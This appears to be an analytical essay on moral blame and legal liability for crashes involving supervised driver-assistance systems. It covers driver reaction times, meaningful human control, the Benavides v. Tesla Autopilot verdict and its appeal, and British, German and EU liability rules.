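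Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more if an autonomous machine has a manual mode, even when nobody uses it. One of their surveys asked 454 Americans about a driverless car that injured a child, according to *The Illusion of Control*, ACSH's summary of the research. An override made people see the human as more of a cause and think more about what the human could have done.

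### What "could have overridden" means

A respectable argument supports this intuition. The driver could have overridden the assistant, doing so would have prevented the crash, and preventing it was the driver's job. Anyone who fails to prevent a harm in those circumstances is responsible for it.

Even with a working override, a driver could have stepped in only if they knew the assistant was failing, had time to respond and were able to respond. Stepping in was fairly the driver's job only if someone had adequately warned them that it would be.

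Suppose a supervised highway system is driving at 25 m/s and the dark object 50 metres ahead is solid. An attentive driver can see the object but not whether the system has detected it. If the system can brake at 8 m/s², it can wait until the car is 39 metres from the object and still stop in time. Until then, a system that is about to brake behaves the same as one that has not detected the object, so the driver can't yet tell whether there is an error to correct.

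The driver also has little time to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on how long drivers take to resume control, reports study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers had a mean of 1.14 seconds. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds hits the object before taking over. One who needs 1.14 seconds and starts immediately has 0.86 seconds left to move 2 metres sideways, which takes a violent but possible acceleration of 5.4 m/s². If the same driver first waits until the 39-metre mark to see whether the system will brake, only 0.42 seconds remain for the swerve, which would then take about 23 m/s², more than twice what the tyres can deliver.

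A driver supervising an automated system can be attentive, quick and reasonable and still crash. The assumption that drivers are able to prevent a crash is even weaker because supervising wears down the attention it requires. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that it is legitimate to blame people for not preventing a crash only if they can be expected to foresee the danger and avert it. If people typically lack the attention span and reaction speed to do so, a conviction is a false statement about the driver. The article cites the legal theorists von Hirsch and Simester, who hold that when a state officially condemns someone as a wrongdoer, the condemnation must be accurate.

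The manual usually warns drivers to stay alert, but a company weakens that warning if it gives its system a name suggesting that the car drives itself, as California's regulator found in Tesla's case. Even a perfectly clear warning doesn't give more time to a driver who has only two seconds to take control.

Whether a driver is to blame for not overriding the system depends on whether they had enough time and reason to do so. If an object is visible from 300 metres and the driver has 12 seconds to respond, a driver who spends that time reading the news is plainly to blame. The ability to override is not enough to blame an attentive driver who has two seconds and no sign that the system has missed anything. Real crashes often fall between these cases, and the existence of an override does not determine who is to blame for them.

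### Responsibility, ability and authority

Beckers and colleagues judge their participants' answers by a principle from Flemisch and colleagues, engineers who wrote about authority in shared control in 2012. A person's responsibility for an outcome should not exceed their ability and authority to control it. If all three had a common scale, the principle would read

responsibility ≤ min(ability, authority)

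Under this principle, responsibility depends on the minimum of authority and ability, so a driver who lacks either one is not responsible for what the car does at that moment. A sleeping driver has the authority to steer but not the ability, and an alert driver lacks the authority if the steer-by-wire system has stopped responding to the wheel.

Ratings of ability and ratings of responsibility have no common scale. Beckers and colleagues plot one against the other and draw a diagonal line as the limit, but 40 points for "can take control" need not correspond to 40 points for "is responsible". They present the line as qualitative, and it is best read that way. It supports the claim that less ability should mean less responsibility, other things being equal, but it cannot be used to calculate how much blame is too much.

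The principle must also specify the time at which ability is judged. A driver who sets off after a sleepless night cannot steer once asleep but could have stayed at home, so responsibility for the crash can rest on that earlier choice. Similarly, the carmaker cannot steer the car at the moment of the crash but had months to decide how the assistant would treat objects it did not recognise.

### Accepting the job in advance

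This point about time can also support holding the driver responsible. Lifeguards who accept a job and then fall asleep are responsible for a drowning, even though they could not have saved anyone while asleep. Likewise, a driver who switches on a supervised system has agreed to watch it, and breaks that agreement by failing to pay attention later. Many of Beckers' participants reasoned this way, writing that the driver had chosen voluntarily and should have known what the car required. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found similar thinking about cars that need no supervision. People held the users responsible because they expected them to foresee the consequences of using such a car, not because they thought the users had more control.

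This is a good reply to the claim that lost ability always excuses a driver, but it does not show that drivers can take on any duty by agreeing to it. If a ten-kilometre beach has one lifeguard, signing the contract makes that person responsible for staying awake and looking, but not for every drowning. Similarly, a driver who agrees to supervise the system must do what a conscientious supervisor would do, such as putting the phone away and stopping when tired. The driver is not responsible for missing a failure that most conscientious supervisors would also have missed.

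Applying this distinction requires knowing how often attentive drivers avoid a given hazard. If 95 in 100 avoid the dark object, a driver who hit it while reading probably crashed because of the reading. If only 20 in 100 avoid it, the reading was still wrong but probably made no difference. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure real ones in a simulator for a particular system and hazard.

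The carmaker also accepted a role when it chose to sell a system that relies on human supervision, even though research on pilots and drivers had long shown that people supervise automation badly. If drivers are responsible because they foresaw a risk and went ahead, so is the company, which knows far more about the risk.

### Gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers fear that nobody will be responsible for certain crashes, because the driver had no real chance to intervene, the engineers could not predict what a learning system would do on that road, and blaming the software makes little sense. They call this a responsibility gap. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* attributes the worry to Matthias and Sparrow, among others.

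The best objection is that the gap appears only if one looks for a person who foresaw that particular crash. Even if the company could not foresee that its system would miss this piece of tyre on this day, it could foresee that the system would miss some objects and that some drivers would not react in time, and it released the system anyway. On this view there are too many candidates for responsibility, since engineers, managers, regulators and the driver all contributed. Nyilasy and colleagues note that one philosopher speaks of "responsibility abundance". *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) also reports recent replies that such cases may be easier to resolve than they first seem.

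The objection shows that a company can owe compensation and an explanation. It is less clear whether any individual inside the company deserves moral blame, because each may have made a small and defensible decision. The company can at least close part of the gap by accepting responsibility. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016. After the fatal Autopilot crash three months later, Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility".

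Tesla's response illustrates the opposite worry, that someone who had little control will be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the automated system and its maker, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi summarise the concept as disproportionate blame for operators with limited control.

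A moral crumple zone requires disproportionate blame, so heavy blame on a driver is evidence of one only if the driver deserved less. Elish's concept includes no standard for how much blame anyone deserves. If the driver in the Texas house crash deliberately held down the accelerator, as alleged, then he deserves most of the blame. Awad's results fit the concept only in part. After missed interventions, the machine was shielded from blame, as Elish describes, but the human received little extra blame. Beckers' study supports the concept better, because its participants recognised the driver's reduced ability but disregarded it when assigning blame.

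### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent both problems through design. George and colleagues set out its two conditions in their simulator study of silent failures. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people (tracking), and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one human (tracing).

A lane keeping system that pushes the driver back towards the dark object fails the tracking condition, because it cannot respond to the driver's excellent reason for leaving the lane. If the crash can be traced only to a driver who had no time to act, the tracing condition is met in name only.

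Later work turned these conditions into four properties that an engineer can check:

- The designers have defined the situations in which using the system is morally acceptable, and the system stays within them.
- The human and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the road.
- The human has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Each action links to at least one person who is aware of being responsible for it.

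The third property resembles Flemisch's principle, but it is a demand on the designer before a crash rather than a limit on blame afterwards.

A serious objection to meaningful human control is that "the relevant people" often have conflicting reasons, as a speeding driver and a pedestrian do. The concept includes no rule for whose reasons should take priority, so someone must still decide who has final authority. Its defenders can answer that designers who apply it must at least state whose reasons they have chosen.

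The fourth property is also too easy to meet on its own. A carmaker could meet it by displaying a message that the driver is responsible at all times, and so create a moral crumple zone. The fourth property offers protection only together with the third, which requires that the driver be able to act.

### Feeling in control

In an experiment published in May 2026, George and colleagues tested whether drivers experience meaningful human control and whether their behaviour reflects it. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community in Delft. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove nine times along 1.4 kilometres of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, swerving into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic. After a manual first run, they did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In each of these eight runs, the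 assistant steered towards a motorcyclist once.

After every automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These included statements that they had enough control, that the car had understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers compared the ratings with measures such as reaction time, steering torque and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist.

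Under haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, kept a longer time to collision and needed less peak force. The two modes did not differ detectably in steering conflict or in the smoothness of the car's path. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it, because they timed the driver's response from the first conflict between the two torques in one mode and from the change of authority in the other. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence that haptic control helped.

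Drivers also rated haptic control higher on control, understanding the car and working together with it. These comparisons were exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

Drivers' sense of control matched their behaviour poorly. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between ratings and measurements but confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car when their torque conflicted more with the assistant's. Another link was significant but ran opposite to the prediction, with drivers who reacted later reporting more control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having done something.

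Even the confirmed link gives designers reason for caution. The assistant followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt that it understood them were mistaken. A carmaker could improve such ratings by reducing the forces on the steering wheel, without making the assistant more responsive to the driver's reasons. A questionnaire can therefore show whether drivers feel in control, but not whether the system meets the tracking condition.

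The ratings of responsibility also need caution. Before driving, the participants had heard that the system might detect objects wrongly and that they had to intervene when it was unsafe. George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them accept responsibility, even though the system's limits may have reduced their ability to fulfil it. This supports the claim that people can take on a role in advance, but it also shows how easily a company can get them to accept responsibility.

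In each of these failures, the assistant was wrong and the driver could see why. The researchers postpone studying the reverse case, in which the assistant has detected a car in the blind spot and the driver has not. In that case, a driver who feels firmly in control might be more likely to override the assistant's correct action.

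## How the law divides liability

Someone has to pay for the injuries from a crash, even if people still disagree about who deserves the blame. Courts in most countries use some version of four doctrines to decide who pays.

Negligence applies mainly to the driver, who is liable for harm that a reasonably careful driver would have avoided. Product liability applies to the carmaker. The injured person must show that the car was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm, but under strict liability they need not show that anyone at the company was careless. Failure to warn is a separate claim that a product was unsafe because its maker did not adequately explain a danger. Comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility, usually in percentages, among everyone who contributed to the harm.

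One crash can involve all four. Suppose a supervised highway system drives a car into the dark object while the driver is reading the news. The driver was negligent. The system may have been defective if a reasonable design would have detected the object, and the carmaker may have failed to warn drivers that the system often misses debris. A jury would then have to assign each party a percentage of the fault.

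In some places, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, so the victim loses the driver's share if the driver cannot pay. In others, each defendant owes the victim the full sum, and one that pays more than its share has to recover the excess from the other defendants. Florida follows the first rule for compensation, which affected the outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*, the first major verdict against Tesla over a death involving Autopilot.

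### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction with a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted.

McGee had switched on Autopilot, which was steering and, on that kind of road, limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph (100 km/h). Autopilot kept steering because it stays engaged when the pedal is 20% down, and McGee never pressed it further. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

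The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 46 metres from the Tahoe, too close for a driver to react and stop. The Tesla crossed the junction and pushed the Tahoe into a couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

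McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at that speed. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot.

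The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. Accounts of the warnings also differ. The order mentions one visual alert, 66 seconds before the crash, warning that cruise control would not brake, and no other alert until Autopilot shut off. Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds before the crash.

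### Four claims against Tesla

Florida has two tests for a defective design, as the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, jurors must consider the technology available when the company made the car.

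The plaintiffs made three claims about the design and one about warnings.

| Claim | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on where Autopilot works | The manual restricted automated steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | In 2019 only one car, a hands-free Cadillac, had such a limit |
| Weak driver monitoring | Checking for hands on the wheel did not make McGee watch the road | Only four cars monitored drivers with cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
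| No emergency braking | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No car in 2019 braked for objects outside its lane, and doing so would have caused false braking |
| Inadequate warnings | The electronic manual was hard to use, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had overstated what the cars could do | The danger was obvious, and McGee neither read the manual nor heeded the alerts |

The monitoring claim looks stronger than the braking claim. Tesla's system had repeatedly recorded McGee's inattention, and he could clear a lockout by shifting gear. But one of the plaintiffs' own experts had not firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. Tesla said that the car detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer.

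Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause. His failure to look up was a but-for cause of the crash, though a crash can have several. It is less clear whether he would have reached for the phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have, since people also use phones in ordinary cars. But the plaintiffs only had to persuade the jury that a defect had more likely than not contributed to the crash.

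An independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla called its failure to produce the evidence earlier a mistake and denied that it was deliberate. According to Tesla's motion, Judge Beth Bloom found before the trial that there was no bad faith by Tesla and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. In October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

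Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors the missing data showed "consciousness of guilt", although the judge had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, later said on a podcast that she thought the jury had awarded those damages because of a cover-up. She was guessing at the jurors' reasons, but her remark gave Tesla a useful argument.

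### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a page of headlines about the case, reports a $329 million verdict, while most later reports give $243 million. The figures in the judgment, quoted in Tesla's motion, explain the difference.

| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.47 million |
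| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Tesla therefore pays only its 33% share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on it alone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the judgment the same way. The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's share, the other $86.43 million of compensation, from Tesla. McGee had already settled with the family, according to a Bloomberg reporter on the same podcast. Before the trial, Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reported.

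The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) argues that the punitive award is not unreasonable for a company worth about a trillion dollars. The award is 0.02% of that value, although the firm calculates it as 0.0002%. Tesla replies that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

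In arguments reported in September, the plaintiffs told the 11th Circuit that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness in its latest known filing, reported on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending then.

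The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no fault. Florida courts sometimes allow punitive damages in strict liability cases, but the plaintiffs have to prove the misconduct separately. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Tesla considers that decision binding here.

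Even if some punitive damages survive, the amount may not. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. According to the Chamber's brief, Judge Bloom used the full $129 million as the baseline, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla argues for its own share of $42.57 million, which would allow $127.71 million. It also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the same amount as its share of the compensation. If the compensation stands, the possible totals are:

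| Punitive damages | Tesla would owe in total |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| None | $42.57 million |

The Chamber makes a good argument for the lower baseline. If the cap depended on the victim's total losses, a company only 1% at fault for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower cap.

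Tesla's supporters also warn that the verdict will discourage innovation. The Chamber argues that Tesla might have reduced its exposure by leaving out driver assistance. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The Chamber assumes that Autopilot made the car safer and that its only fault was not doing more. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made this driver less careful. If a feature encourages people to stop watching the road, it is reasonable to require safeguards that a car without the feature would not need. The innovation argument is stronger for emergency braking, which prevents many crashes and gives drivers little reason to look away.

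### What one verdict can show

Based on their survey experiments, Awad and colleagues feared that juries would not hold carmakers liable when both driver and machine had erred. This jury did hold Tesla liable, but it gave the company the smaller share of fault, and less than the survey might suggest. In the survey, when a human monitor missed a machine's error, the machine received 44% of the pair's combined blame score. The comparison is rough because those scores were not shares of fault, and McGee was controlling the speed as well as monitoring.

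The 33% share may be lenient, even though the $200 million award is not. To test this, researchers would need to show other jurors the same crash with a human steering instead of Autopilot.

The facts of *Benavides* were also unusual. The victims were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot, the driver's inattention was extreme, and the jury heard days of argument about missing data. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, and that the driver in that crash had been drinking. Since 2023, drivers in Florida who sue over their own injuries generally recover nothing if they were more than half at fault, so a driver with McGee's 67% share of the fault would get no compensation.

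Settlements make it even harder to generalise, because the cases that reach a jury are not a random sample. Tesla has settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). In August 2026 it agreed to settle another, over a 2023 Autopilot crash in California that killed the driver and seriously injured a passenger (Kang, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The car had hit a fire truck, and Tesla settled just before a jury could hear the case (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, 2026).

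The suit over the Texas house crash could test Tesla's accelerator defence more severely. McGee pressed the pedal at most 20% of the way down and Autopilot kept steering, whereas the Texas driver pressed it to 100%. That difference helps Tesla argue that the driver alone caused the crash, but the family could reply that the car was defective because it did not limit its speed on a residential street.

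### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. While the system drives, the person behind the wheel is a "user-in-charge" and is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, but they must take over when the car issues a proper request. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

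Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027.

In Germany, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody drove badly. The keeper's insurer pays, up to a legal limit. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Since 2017, cars with highly or fully automated driving functions must store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The rule is meant to prevent drivers from falsely blaming the system and carmakers from falsely blaming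 the driver.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, so a driving program can be defective even if every mechanical part works. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces later through updates, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety while the software remains under its control.

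The directive makes such cases easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

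Under these rules, a carmaker that withheld crash data despite a court order to disclose them would have to prove that its car was not defective. A bystander could also recover full compensation from the carmaker even if the driver was partly to blame. If these rules had applied in *Benavides* and the damages had been the same, Tesla would have owed all $129 million and would have had to seek McGee's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

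### Two swerves around the dark object

In the first hypothetical case, the dark object is solid and the driver swerves correctly, but the assistant's resistance makes the car hit it, injuring a passenger. In the second, the object is tar, and the driver swerves into a car in the left lane while the assistant does nothing, injuring people in the other car. The table shows the likely liability in each case under each set of rules.

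| Rules | Assistant resists a correct swerve | Assistant fails to correct a wrong swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The passenger must prove a defect or inadequate warning, and the carmaker owes only its share if the jury also faults the driver | The driver is negligent, and a defect claim is difficult if no comparable car would have intervened |
| Britain | The self-driving rules do not apply, and the driver's insurer may owe nothing if the driver was careful | The driver's insurer pays |
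| Germany | The keeper's insurer pays, whether or not the driver was careful | The keeper's insurer pays |
| EU directive | The carmaker owes full compensation if the assistant was defective | The carmaker also owes full compensation if the assistant was defective, even though the driver was at fault |

In the first case, the passenger is better off in Germany than in Britain, although the driver made no mistake in either. In Britain, the passenger would have been better off in a car that was driving itself, because its insurer would have had to pay. With shared control, the passenger may instead have to bring a technical case against the carmaker.

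That case is also hard to win. Lane keeping that pushes towards the lane centre is working as designed, so a court might not consider it an "obvious malfunction". The passenger would do better to show that a reasonable design would have yielded sooner to firm steering. The carmaker could answer that such an assistant would also yield more often to drivers who were making a mistake.

In the second case, the injured people have a clear claim against the driver, but their claim against the carmaker depends on what the assistant was for. The EU directive requires a court assessing a product whose purpose is to prevent damage to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This helps the claimants much more if the carmaker sold the assistant as protection against unsafe lane changes than if it advertised the assistant only as a way to follow lane lines.

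The difference between these cases can give carmakers an incentive to build less safe assistants. Suppose one assistant prevents 100 crashes and causes 5, while another that intervenes less often prevents 50 and causes 1. The first reduces crashes by 95 and the second by only 49. But if courts hold carmakers liable only for the crashes their assistants cause, the first costs its maker five times as much. Liability for missed interventions reduces this incentive, but it could also push carmakers towards assistants that intervene too often. Courts therefore need to compare whole designs, including the crashes each one prevents.

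### When both are driving

The British self-driving rules and the German recording rule suit traded control. If a car drives itself for ten minutes, hands control to the driver and then crashes, a record of the handover shows who was in charge when it crashed. Neither of the two swerves involves a handover, so a log of control changes would be empty, even though the assistant's push decided the outcome in the first case.

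A similar problem arose in *Benavides*. Tesla argued that McGee was driving and that "the car wasn't driving itself", but the court noted in its order that the car continued to steer while he pressed the accelerator. Both descriptions are partly right. McGee controlled the speed and Autopilot the steering, so the facts don't support naming only one of them as the driver. The jury's percentages allowed for both contributions but did not show how jurors had weighed them.

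A driver's legal right to override the assistant does not solve this. In the first swerve, the driver may overpower the assistant's push but lose a second doing so, which quadruples the sideways acceleration needed to clear the object. A court that treats the override as proof that the driver was in control would blame the driver for a delay the assistant caused.

The German approach, in which the keeper's insurer pays first, suits shared control best for injured passengers and bystanders, because they don't have to prove who moved the wheel. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker, but it would need separate records of the driver's and the assistant's steering. The German recording rule does not require these records, and a court can order a carmaker to disclose only the evidence it has.
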